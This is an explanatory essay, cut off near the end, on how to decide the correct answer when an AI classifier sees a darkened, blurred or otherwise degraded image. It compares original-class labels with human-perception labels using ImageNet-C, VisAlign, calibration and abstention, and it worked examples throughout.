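# Original class or human perception: what counts as correct when an AI classifies a degraded image

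## What counts as a correct answer on a degraded image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as elephant, tiger and bear. Researchers evaluate it by comparing its answers with labels, the answers that somebody has recorded as correct. A clear photograph of one animal rarely leaves much doubt about its label. A degraded image is one that has lost information through darkness, blur, noise, fog, cropping or a similar change. Its label can be very doubtful, because a viewer may no longer be able to tell what was in front of the camera.

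Suppose a photograph of an elephant is darkened to three levels. The first version is slightly dim, and everyone still sees the elephant. The second is so dark that about half of viewers recognise the animal and the rest say they cannot tell. In the third, every pixel is black. Whether "elephant" is the correct answer depends on the standard. One standard is based on the original class, which is the label of the clean photograph or, for a picture taken in the dark, of the real object in front of the camera. Another is based on what people perceive when they look at the degraded version. A third is based on the probabilities that an ideal observer, a theoretical classifier that uses all the information in the degraded image, would give to each class.

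| Version of the photograph | Original class | What people perceive | What the image can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dark | Elephant | Elephant | Elephant, almost certainly |
| So dark that about half of viewers recognise it | Elephant | "Elephant" from about half, "cannot tell" from the rest | Depends on what the pixels retain: elephant with high probability, or with much less |
| Fully black | Elephant | Cannot tell | No class in particular; commoner classes are likelier |

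The choice of standard makes no difference for the dim photograph, but it does at the second brightness. The last column is hard to fill in there because a file can store differences that the eye misses. Pixel values of 3 and 5, on a scale that runs to 255, both look black on most screens, but a program can tell them apart. So half of the viewers may be giving up on a picture that still has a usable outline. Or the darkening may have erased the outline, in which case the viewers who said "elephant" were partly guessing.

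If an image of an elephant and an image of a tiger are the same size, blacking them out completely turns both into identical grids of zeros. A classifier that answers "elephant" for the first therefore gives the same answer for the second, unless it picks at random. The first answer is right and the second wrong only under the original-class standard.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable settings. During training, developers feed the network labelled pictures and gradually adjust the settings so that its output moves towards the labels. The trained network turns the grid into one score per class. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities by raising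 the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results (*Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, 2023).

Suppose the list holds only elephant, rhinoceros and bear, and their scores for the dim photograph are 4, 2 and 1. Raising e to each score gives about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier answers "elephant", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer, is 84%.

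The probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes on the list, so a black image also gets an answer. If its three scores were equal, each class would get a third, which would be a reasonable way to report ignorance. But the formula doesn't make them equal, and a network trained only on clear pictures may also produce scores of 4, 2 and 1 for a black one.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tests five vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, and measures their confidence in two ways. The experimenters began each reply with the word "Answer:" so that the next token (a word or piece of a word) was the model's choice among the options. They took the probability of that token, rescaled so that the options' probabilities add up to one, as the internal confidence. They also had the model write out a confidence figure, which they recorded separately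 because it can differ from the internal one.

### Where the label comes from

Researchers usually make degraded test images by taking labelled clean photographs, degrading them with software and keeping the labels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the ImageNet-C benchmark this way from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In their notation, x is the clean picture, y its label, c a corruption and f the classifier, and an answer is correct when f(c(x)) = y. The classifier therefore receives only the corrupted picture c(x) but is graded against the label of the clean picture x.

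That transfer needs a justification, which is easy to give when the changes are small. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) studies pictures that an experimenter has altered slightly to mislead a classifier, and it discusses what counts as a mistake. Whether a number is prime has an objectively correct answer, and nobody would want a machine to copy the answers of hurried people. For object recognition, the paper calls it challenging to define a mistake. It uses the label that people gave to the clean picture, on the assumption that such small alterations do not change the true class. This assumption is sensible for a faint pattern over a clear elephant. It does not obviously hold for an elephant under heavy darkness, because the object is the same but the picture has lost most of what made it a picture of an elephant.

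### Degradation and severity

Researchers describe a degradation by its type and severity. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) defines the type as the mechanism, such as noise or fog, and the severity level as its strength. ImageNet-C has 15 types, each at five levels. *VisAlign* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for comparing classifiers with people on pictures of ten mammals, follows the same approach but goes up to level 10.

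Degradation levels have no physical unit, and the same level of two degradations can do different amounts of damage. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on about 100 food photographs, with four dishes to choose from each time and three levels of every degradation. Level 3 of low light cut the brightness to 15% and added noise. One of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B, fell from 99% correct on clean pictures to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. At level 3 of JPEG compression, which shrinks the file and leaves blocky marks, the same model still got 95%.

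The same degradation at the same setting can affect two pictures differently, so a severity level alone is poor evidence of whether people can still see the object. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, give the example of brightening, which makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore prefer to measure the visible change in each picture, using an automatic estimate that runs from 0 (no loss of visual quality) to 1 (all visual information distorted).

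### Calibration

Confidence is useful only if it means something, and calibration is the usual test. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of the answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To measure the disagreement, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, counting larger groups for more. The result is the expected calibration error, for which *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

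ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and n the number of all answers.

The best-known finding about calibration is that neural networks are overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the average confidence of a ResNet, then a modern design, was well above its accuracy, whereas the confidence of the older and simpler LeNet closely matched its accuracy. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks such as ConvNeXt tend to be underconfident on clean images. On ImageNet-C, their accuracy and calibration error both fell as the degradation became more severe. Degradation raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled these networks' initial underconfidence.

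Calibration is measured over many answers together, so a classifier can score well without using the image. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* mentions the extreme case of a forecaster that always reports how common each class is, which has zero calibration error. That report is useless for a clear photograph, but for a fully black one it is the best anybody could do. In Ferdous's test, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly as insensitive to the image, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 under all 19 conditions. This was close to the model's accuracy when it got at least nine in ten answers right, but at the darkest level the calibration error was 0.65.

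All of these figures depend on which answers count as correct, as in the elephant example. Suppose a classifier names a class with 90% confidence on each of 100 very dark pictures and matches the original class in 90. Judged by the original class, it is perfectly calibrated. But suppose also that most viewers can recognise the animal in only 40 of the pictures, all of which the classifier got right, and that under the human standard the correct answer for the other 60 is "cannot tell". Accuracy then drops to 40%, and the same outputs are overconfident by 50 points.

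### Abstention

Abstaining means declining to name a class because the image does not show enough. A plain classifier cannot abstain, so developers add the option in several ways. They can discard any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, or add an extra output for "cannot tell" beside the ordinary classes. With a vision-language model, they can write the option into the question. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* used "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" in one prompt and "I don't know" in another, because wording is known to affect how often models abstain.

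Models differ greatly in whether they decline to answer when the prompt doesn't invite them to. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether vision-language models can combine several views of a scene, includes a condition in which models received the questions without the images. Three of the models never declined to answer. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B-IT, declined every consistency question and 293 of 300 spatial-relation questions, but only 21 of 700 counting questions.

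How much credit abstention deserves again depends on the standard. Plain original-class scoring counts "cannot tell" on the black photograph as a miss, the same as "tiger", while the human standard counts it as correct. The ideal observer's probabilities aren't enough to decide when to abstain, because whether to act on a 60% chance of an elephant also depends on how bad a wrong answer would be.

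### Who needs an answer

ImageNet-C counts the original class as correct at every level of damage, and Hekler and colleagues used all five levels in their measurements. *SwordBench* (2026) also uses images from ImageNet-C but leaves out level 5, on the grounds that the damage often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. Doing well on level 5 images therefore improves a classifier's results in Hekler and colleagues' measurements but not in *SwordBench*.

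Safety engineers need a requirement that they can check before a system goes into use. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, wrote one for machine vision, with driving as a leading example. Their requirement is that changes to an image that do not affect people's decisions should not affect the system's either. In experiments with about 2,000 participants, they measured how much change people tolerate. For artificial frost on pictures of cars, the system's accuracy must not drop as long as the visible change stays at or below 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. This combines two of the standards, because the system must still give the correct class within the limit, and human perception only determines where the limit is. The requirement does not apply to images changed beyond that limit.

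Scientists who compare human and machine vision must decide what counts as correct for people as well as for machines. Shen and colleagues showed 7,718 participants each picture for a fifth of a second and had them choose one of 16 categories. The task had no "cannot tell" option, so someone who saw nothing recognisable had to guess, and the study measured accuracy by comparing that guess with the original class. Testing people therefore does not mean that a study uses human perception as its standard for a correct answer.

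In VisAlign, Lee and colleagues used labels from human viewers for the degraded pictures. They argued against the view that a model should always recover the original class just because every such picture began as a clear one. They also discussed the possibility that a machine might recognise an elephant in a dark room when people cannot.

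## Judging by the original class

Under the original-class standard, a classifier f's prediction on a degraded image x′ = c(x) is correct if it matches the label y of the clean photograph x, no matter how much of the object the degradation hides.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a classifier's corruption robustness as its average accuracy under this rule:

corruption robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

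P is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn photograph its original label after corruption c. E_c averages this probability over many corruptions, ideally weighting each by how often it occurs in the real world. Robustness to adversarial attacks instead concerns the worst small change that an attacker can find.

Sometimes an image has no label, for example when a camera is already in use and nobody has recorded what is in front of it. In that case, Shen and colleagues measure prediction consistency, f(x′) = f(x), which requires the classifier to give the same answer before and after the damage. A consistent classifier can still be wrong, but like judging by the original class, this measure assumes that damage to a picture should not change the answer.

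### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption: three of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each type at five levels of severity to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) puts the total at 3.75 million test images. The software randomizes the corruptions where possible, so the fog pattern differs between photographs. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it was not trained on.

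For each corruption c, the Corruption Error compares the classifier's error rates E with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of the classifier) / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ of AlexNet)

The subscripts 1 to 5 are the severity levels. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE_c values, and lower is better. Suppose a classifier's error rates on fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%, and AlexNet's are 50%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 95%. The sums are 270 and 360, so the classifier's Corruption Error for fog is 270/360, or 75%. If its Corruption Error for brightness were 55% and there were no other corruptions, its mCE would be 65%. In the original paper, ResNet-50's Corruption Errors ranged from 57% (brightness) to 89% (frosted-glass blur), and its mCE was 76.7%.

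Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, they say fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. So they knew that a corruption can hide the class, but they kept the original label and treated this as a difference in difficulty that the score should even out.

An mCE can also fall simply because a classifier has become better on clean photographs. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of those, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100%. They concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two networks, and that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

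### The convention today

Before ImageNet-C, Dodge and Karam (2017) had already graded both people and networks against the original label in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. ImageNet-C added a fixed set of images and a single score, and other researchers copied both. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe ImageNet-C as the long-standing de facto standard for testing classifiers on unfamiliar images.

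Recent benchmarks still use the score, but with a different reference network. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies it to handwritten Tamil characters and divides each network's errors by those of VGG16-BN. The network MnasNet was more than 97% accurate on clean characters but had an mCE of 1.85, so it made nearly twice as many errors as VGG16-BN on damaged ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) extends the score to vision-language models and 49 types of corruption. On one of its two question sets, the most robust model, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference model.

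Models have improved a great deal on ImageNet-C. DINOv2 was at the top of the leaderboard when Shen and colleagues tested it for their 2024 paper. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 24.1 for DINOv2 and 19.6 for its successor, DINOv3 (lower is better). Li and colleagues argue that such scores are close to saturation and no longer show what they used to. Current models learn from huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore come from having seen similar damage in training. This is a problem for the benchmark's claim to test unfamiliar damage, whatever standard of correctness is used.

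### Arguments for keeping the label

Experimenters know the original class, provided the clean label is right, because they start with a labelled photograph and degrade it themselves. Dodge and Karam took their pictures from ImageNet without checking them and warned that some might have a wrong label or show more than one dog. Li and colleagues removed such pictures from their own test by hand. Such errors are unrelated to degradation, though, and cause problems for every standard.

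The original label also costs nothing. The 3.75 million images in ImageNet-C take their labels from 50,000 original photographs, so nobody had to look at the corrupted versions to label them. Shen and colleagues needed thousands of paid participants to collect about 70,000 human answers on corrupted images. Collecting one answer for every image in ImageNet-C would take more than fifty times as many answers, and one per image is far too few to show how much people disagree.

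Another advantage of the original class is that it does not depend on who looks at the image. What people see in a dark photograph varies with the screen, the room's lighting, the time allowed and what they know about the subject. Dodge and Karam asked people to tell ten breeds of dog apart, which a breeder would presumably do better than most. Anyone building a benchmark from human answers has to decide whose answers count and under which conditions, and two laboratories may decide differently.

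Judging by the original class also allows a machine to score higher than people. If the correct answer were whatever people say, a machine that correctly identified an image they couldn't would be marked wrong. Dodge and Karam found some images that a network classified correctly and at least 90% of their participants got wrong. They could count these as successes for the network only because the labels didn't come from the participants.

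I see no serious problem with these arguments as reasons to record the original class. They are weaker reasons to call it the correct answer, because none of them concerns the degraded image. If someone writes "elephant" on the back of a photograph and then burns the photograph, the label is still known, free, independent of the viewer and not limited by human eyesight. To be the correct answer for the image a classifier receives, the label must also be connected to that image.

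### When the image no longer supports the label

Li and colleagues state the missing premise. Their corruptions are supposed to change P(X), the distribution of images, without changing P(Y|X), the probability of each class given an image. Statisticians call this a covariate shift. The premise is reasonable for mild damage.

Whether it holds for stronger damage depends on how many different photographs could have led to the same degraded image. If the corruption works on the pixels alone, without regard to the label, then

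P(y | x′) = Σ P(y | x) × P(x | x′)

The sum runs over all the clean photographs x that could have become x′, each weighted by how likely it is to be the source. If they all show elephants, the degraded image is certainly of an elephant. If they show different animals, the probability is divided among those animals, even though the photograph the experimenter used had a single clear label.

Suppose heavy fog turns 100 photographs, 60 of elephants, 30 of rhinoceroses and 10 of bears, into the same grey smear. An ideal observer would give the smear a 60% chance of being an elephant. The original-class standard requires the answer "elephant" for 60 copies of the smear, "rhinoceros" for 30 and "bear" for 10, even though the copies are identical.

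In the extreme case, the degraded image is completely black. Any photograph could have produced it, so the probability of each class is just its base rate, the share of photographs that belong to it. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, so every class has a probability of 0.1%. A blackened photograph of an elephant is still labeled "elephant", as if the probability of that class were near 100%.

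Covariate shift compares the training images with the test images, and requires only that the same image has the same class probabilities in both collections. Black images can meet that requirement if those in the training set also came from all the classes in equal numbers. Each class then has a probability of 0.1% for a black image, so the premise is true but doesn't support "elephant" as the correct answer.

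A better defence is that average accuracy against the original class is a fair way to compare how well classifiers use what is left in the images, even where the label of an individual image is no guide to the best answer. Over a large test, the original labels occur in the proportions that the degraded images support. A classifier that always answers "elephant" for the grey smear is right 60 times in 100, and one that always answers "bear" is right 10 times, so the first gets the better score, as it should. On black images, every classifier gets about one answer in a thousand right.

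Images without any information still distort the mCE. In the fog example above, the classifier had 75% of AlexNet's errors. A sixth level at which both networks failed on nearly every image would add about 100 to each sum and raise the figure to 370/460, or 80%. The classifier would look less robust even though it did no worse than AlexNet at the new level.

### Do benchmark images stay recognisable?

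The usual reply to the black image is that benchmarks do not degrade images that much. *MoireDB* (2025) says that people can still identify images with such corruptions with high accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich begin their paper by observing that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people. Part of the original case for keeping the label, then, is that the classifier should answer "elephant" because people still can.

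The reply works for the lower levels, but the benchmarks' own descriptions count against it at the upper ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that their corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing", and *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 because the object is often obscured. Li and colleagues set the highest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard network does no better than chance. Shen and colleagues average accuracy evenly over their whole scale of visible change, including total distortion.

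A test that goes from nearly perfect performance down to chance shows where performance breaks down and leaves room for better models. An image may also still contain information about its class when people perform at chance. Li and colleagues trained a network on their distortions and found that it could still use much of the information that remained. But if a benchmark is designed so that people fall to chance at some level of distortion, human recognition can't justify its labels at that level.

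### What severity levels measure

Severity levels are poor evidence of what people can still see, so a severity cutoff is a poor way to decide when to drop the original label. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, show how uneven the levels are. They classify degradations by cause (the environment, the lens and sensor, the processing software, or a fault in transmission) and by visible effect, such as blur or noise. Then they measure how far each severity level moves an image from its original.

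They used several measures, two of which appear below for some ImageNet-C corruptions. PSNR, given in decibels, compares two images pixel by pixel, and a lower value means more damage. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different they look, and a higher value means more damage.

| Corruption | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 | LPIPS, level 1 | LPIPS, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 10.6 | 0.329 | 0.664 |
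| Fog | 13.9 | 11.8 | 0.206 | 0.404 |
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 24.4 | 0.215 | 0.416 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 18.2 | 0.424 | 0.404 |

A higher level does not always mean more damage. Elastic distortion does less damage at level 5 than at level 1 by both PSNR and LPIPS. The two measures also rank some distortions differently. The strongest JPEG compression is milder than the weakest Gaussian noise by PSNR but more severe by LPIPS. Levels are even harder to compare across software packages, because two programs can both offer five levels of "Gaussian blur" but apply different amounts of blur at the same level.

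Replacing the levels with one of these measures would not solve the problem, because they all compare the degraded image with the clean one and so show only how much has changed. A large change need not remove the features that identify an elephant. Brightening, for example, changes nearly every pixel but can leave the outlines intact. At level 5, brightness has a PSNR of 9.4, which indicates more damage than fog at the same level, yet fog is the corruption that Hendrycks and Dietterich single out for hiding the class. Becker and colleagues therefore call their measurements descriptive and warn against treating them as a guide to how hard an image is to recognise.

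### People and networks under the same rule

Testing people is a more direct way to find out whether the class is still recognisable. Dodge and Karam did this, keeping the original class as the correct answer, to learn why networks do badly on distorted images. If people did equally badly, the images might be too hard, but if people did better, the networks must be missing information still in the images.

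Dodge and Karam chose ten dog breeds from ImageNet, so that the classes would be easy to confuse, and 20 test photographs of each. They applied five levels of blur to half of the photographs and five levels of noise to the other half. The noise went unusually high, to a standard deviation of 200 on pixel values that run to 255, because people in a preliminary test still did well at 100. Fifteen people took part online and could look at example photographs of each breed throughout. They had to choose one of the ten breeds, with no "don't know" option, because Dodge and Karam wanted to match the networks, which always name a class.

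Participants first saw each photograph in its most distorted version. If they named the breed correctly, the experimenters assumed they would also recognise the clearer versions. If not, they saw a less distorted version later. Three networks (VGG16, Inception version 3 and ResNet-50) went through the same procedure, first trained only on clean pictures and then with additional training on noisy or blurred ones.

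People classified 92.9% of clean photographs correctly, excluding one participant who scored 8%, and the networks did about as well. People were clearly more accurate on distorted photographs. Additional training helped the networks, but they remained less accurate than people. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the networks lost it faster under noise.

The procedure may have favoured people a little. A person who recognises nothing in the three most distorted versions and guesses anew each time has a 10% chance of being right the first time, but a 27% chance of being right at least once. One lucky guess then counts for all the clearer versions. A network that gives the same wrong answer every time gets no benefit from the extra attempts. Guessing helps only with pictures that a participant could not recognise, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

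Repeated answers were common. At high distortion, the networks without additional training put most images into one or two of the ten breeds. A network that calls every picture a dalmatian gets only the dalmatians right. Its accuracy of 10% correctly shows that it has learned nothing from the pictures, but each dalmatian still counts as a correct answer. For the pictures that people could recognise, the original class was a fair standard, and the networks' answers were clear mistakes. Where people also failed, their answers cannot settle whether the breed could still be identified from the picture.

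## Judging by what humans can perceive

Dodge and Karam used people only for comparison and took the correct answers from the clean photographs. Other researchers have given human viewers a larger role. Lee and colleagues label each degraded image with the answers people give to it, so "cannot tell" is the correct answer for a picture that nobody can recognise. Hu and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues, use people to find out how much damage a classifier should be able to withstand, but they still grade its answers by the original class or by its own answer to the clean picture.

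### Labels from human viewers

An ordinary label names one class, while a human label distribution gives the share of people who chose each answer. For example, a dark photograph might be labeled 60% "elephant" and 40% "cannot tell".

Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, the forerunner of such datasets, in 2019. It gives human label distributions for the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. Lee and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H comes only from the poor quality of the pictures, and that the distributions cover only the ten classes. Someone who could not make out a picture had no way to report that, so a blind guess looks the same in the data as a sincere judgement.

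VisAlign adds the option of reporting that nothing is recognisable. The argument for using human labels starts with a picture of an animal that an experimenter gradually damages. Eventually the animal's features disappear, and a classifier that still names the animal is responding to noise. Severity levels cannot mark that point, so Lee and colleagues conclude that people have to look at each picture and report whether they recognise anything. This conclusion also assumes that features people cannot see are no basis for an answer. One reason to doubt that assumption is that dark pixels can look alike on a screen but have different values in the file, which a classifier could use.

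The VisAlign test set has 900 pictures. Lee and colleagues chose the correct response for 700 of them themselves. They decided that a model should classify clear photographs of the ten mammals and decline to classify trucks, donkeys or drawings of elephants. The other 200 pictures are degraded, and only these have human label distributions. Each is either cropped or altered with one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at a strength from 1 to 10.

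The ten classes are tiger, rhinoceros, camel, giraffe, elephant, zebra, gorilla, kangaroo, bear and human. Lee and colleagues wanted classes with clear boundaries, which everyday objects often lack (a dictionary definition of "car" may or may not include trucks). They also needed animals that ordinary people know. Two zoologists checked the list.

To collect the labels, Lee and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker classified 35 pictures, ten of which were distractors showing something other than the ten mammals. Without the distractors, workers might have assumed that every dark picture contained one of the listed animals. Lee and colleagues threw out the answers of anyone who named a mammal for an obvious distractor, such as a clear picture of a cup. This left answers from 134 people for each degraded picture.

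People hesitated between two or more animals on only 17 of the 200 degraded pictures (8.5%). On the other pictures where opinion was divided, the split was between one animal and "cannot tell". So the human labels and the original class seem to conflict mostly over whether an animal should be named at all, and much less often over which one.

VisAlign's 200 degraded pictures cover 16 kinds of damage at ten strengths, which leaves little more than one picture for each of the 160 combinations. The set can show how closely a model's answers match people's on degraded pictures in general, but not, for example, how quickly people stop recognising animals as fog thickens.

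### What "cannot tell" includes

The eleventh option in the survey was "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". Workers had to choose it whether they clearly saw a jaguar, were torn between a tiger and a zebra, or saw only a black rectangle. The difference could matter to a safety engineer, because a worker who clearly saw a jaguar knows what is in the picture, while one who saw only a black rectangle does not.

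Workers were also told to name an animal only if they were certain, so the shares in the label are not probabilities. Suppose every viewer of a dark picture is 70% sure that it shows an elephant. If they all follow the instructions, the label is 100% "cannot tell". If instead half of the viewers see an elephant clearly and the other half see nothing, the label is 50% "elephant" and 50% "cannot tell", even though viewers are less sure on average. Asking viewers for a best guess and a separate rating of certainty would distinguish these cases.

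### Are 134 people enough?

The number of people per picture comes from a standard formula for surveys. If p is the true share of people who would give some answer, and ξ is the margin of error at roughly 95% confidence, the number n of people must satisfy

n ≥ 4p(1 − p) / ξ² + 1

Lee and colleagues wanted a margin of 5 percentage points. They did not know p in advance, so they set it to 1/11, the share each answer would get if people were split evenly among the 11 options. The formula then gives 134.

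This assumption is hard to defend. If people's answers were spread evenly over ten mammals and "cannot tell", they would be choosing at random, but real viewers mostly choose one animal or decline. The margin is widest when p is one half, where people are most divided and a human label distribution is most useful.

| True share of an answer | People needed for a margin of ±5 points | Margin with 134 people |
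|---|---|---|
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 134 | ±5.0 points |
| 20% | 257 | ±6.9 points |
| 50% | 401 | ±8.7 points |

Oddly, setting p to one over the number of options also means that the more classes there are, the fewer people one needs. For chest X-rays with 14 diseases, Lee and colleagues arrive at 107 radiologists per image. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same calculation gives three people.

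The wider margin has very little effect on the average distance between models and people. If the true split is 50/50 and the survey returns 58.7/41.3, the two distributions are only 0.06 apart on the distance scale described below, and the models' distances from people are mostly ten times as large. The margin matters more for decisions about single pictures. Lee and colleagues also compute a reliability score, in which the desired action is to name the animal if more than half of viewers recognise it and to abstain otherwise. If 55% of 134 people recognise the animal in a picture, the true share could easily be half or less.

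Lee and colleagues also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Workers who saw the same picture twice, without being told, mostly repeated their answer (κ = 0.91). Between different workers, kappa was 0.80. Observed agreement is never lower than a positive kappa, so two workers picked at random must have agreed at least 80% of the time. Two workers agree only half the time on a picture that splits people evenly between two answers, so at most 40% of the pictures could have split them that way. People evidently label degraded pictures fairly consistently, at least when they choose from ten familiar animals and a "cannot tell" option.

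Another statistic cannot be right as described. Lee and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88 to argue that 100 pictures per category are enough. Alpha measures how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it, and values between 0.75 and 0.9 count as good here. They scored each worker's answer to each picture as 1 or 0, and give 127.1 as the sum of the variances over 100 pictures. But the variance of a score that can only be 1 or 0 is at most 0.25, so 100 variances can sum to at most about 25. Either the figure or its description must be wrong, so the claim that the test is large enough needs other support.

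### Measuring the distance from people

A model that is to match human labels must give 11 probabilities, one for each mammal and one for "cannot tell". Lee and colleagues compare these with the human shares using the Hellinger distance. With pᵢ for the share of people who chose option i and qᵢ for the model's probability, its standard form is

H = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ) = √( 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) )

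The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. If people are split 60/40 between "elephant" and "cannot tell", a model that gives "elephant" 60% and "rhinoceros" 40% has a distance of √(1 − 0.6), about 0.63.

One sound reason for choosing the Hellinger distance is that it remains finite when a model gives zero probability to an option that some people chose, as a classifier with no way to abstain constantly does. The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence becomes infinite in such cases.

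Their other reason is that the Hellinger distance also takes account of how a model spreads its probability over the wrong answers, but their example does not show this under the standard formula. In the example, all people choose the first of three options, so the human distribution is [1, 0, 0]. One model outputs [0.3, 0, 0.7] and another [0.3, 0.4, 0.3]. Lee and colleagues write that the two models have the same KL divergence but different Hellinger distances. The standard formula gives both a Hellinger distance of √(1 − √0.3), or 0.673, because every term of the sum Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is zero where the human share is zero.

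In the preprint, Lee and colleagues depart from the standard formula by leaving out the outer square root and adding up the absolute differences |√pᵢ − √qᵢ| before dividing by √2. This version does give the two outputs different distances, 0.911 and 1.154, but the second value contradicts their statement that the distance lies between 0 and 1. Reading the small 2 in the formula as an exponent doesn't help, because both outputs then get 0.640 and the maximum becomes 1.414.

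The reported results fit the standard formula. Some models gave almost no probability to "cannot tell" on pictures where it was the only correct answer, and their reported distances are 1.000, the maximum under the standard formula. Either reading of the printed formula would give at least 1.41. The mistake is therefore probably in the explanation rather than the scores.

Lee and colleagues want to distinguish between two models that each give a clear tiger 70%. One gives the remaining 30% to "cannot tell", which expresses uncertainty, while the other spreads it over a zebra, an elephant and a giraffe, which are wrong answers. When everyone asked says "tiger", the standard Hellinger distance gives both models the same score. It can separate them only when some people choose "cannot tell" or one of the other three animals.

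### How models scored in 2023

Lee and colleagues trained five networks (ViT, Swin Transformer, DenseNet, ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer) on clear pictures of the ten mammals. They used 1,250 pictures per class and held back a tenth of them for validation. None of the networks had an output for "cannot tell", so the experimenters added one using eight methods. One method uses the entropy of the ten probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and raises the probability of "cannot tell" when no class stands out. Another, KNN (k-nearest neighbours), uses the distance between a picture and the most similar training pictures in the network's internal representation. The experimenters then scaled down the ten class probabilities so that all 11 probabilities added up to one.

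On the degraded pictures, the average distance from people ranged from 0.543 (Swin Transformer with KNN) to 0.767 (ViT with a modified softmax method). If everyone agrees on a picture, a distance of 0.543 means that the model gave their answer a probability of 50%, and 0.767 means that it gave 17%. If people split evenly between "elephant" and "cannot tell", a model that is completely sure of "elephant" has a distance of 0.541, about the same as the best combination's average.

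The method for adding "cannot tell" affected the score more than the network did. With KNN, the five networks scored between 0.543 and 0.612. With the Swin Transformer, the eight methods scored between 0.543 and 0.736. These figures therefore reflect how researchers turned a classifier's output into abstention as much as what the classifier could perceive. KNN also did worse than another method on clear, unaltered pictures, where the same Swin Transformer scored 0.370 with KNN and 0.085 with the other method. Some of KNN's success on damaged pictures came from a tendency to abstain on any picture, clear or damaged.

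A further experiment suggests that the small training set was a large part of the problem. When Lee and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, the distance of ViT with the entropy method fell from 0.671 to 0.262 on the degraded pictures. A distance of 0.262 corresponds to a probability of 87% for the agreed answer on a unanimous picture. Pre-training did not help every network this much, and DenseNet with the same method stayed at about 0.61. The networks may also have seen some of the clean originals during pre-training, because the degraded test pictures come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet.

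All of these networks are several generations old, and none is a vision-language model. Developers who want to test a newer model can download the 900 pictures and submit 11 numbers for each picture to a leaderboard. Lee and colleagues keep the labels private so that developers can't train on them.

### Letting people set the limit

For their safety requirement, Hu and colleagues measure once how much visible change people tolerate, because nobody can survey 134 people about every picture a car's vision system might encounter.

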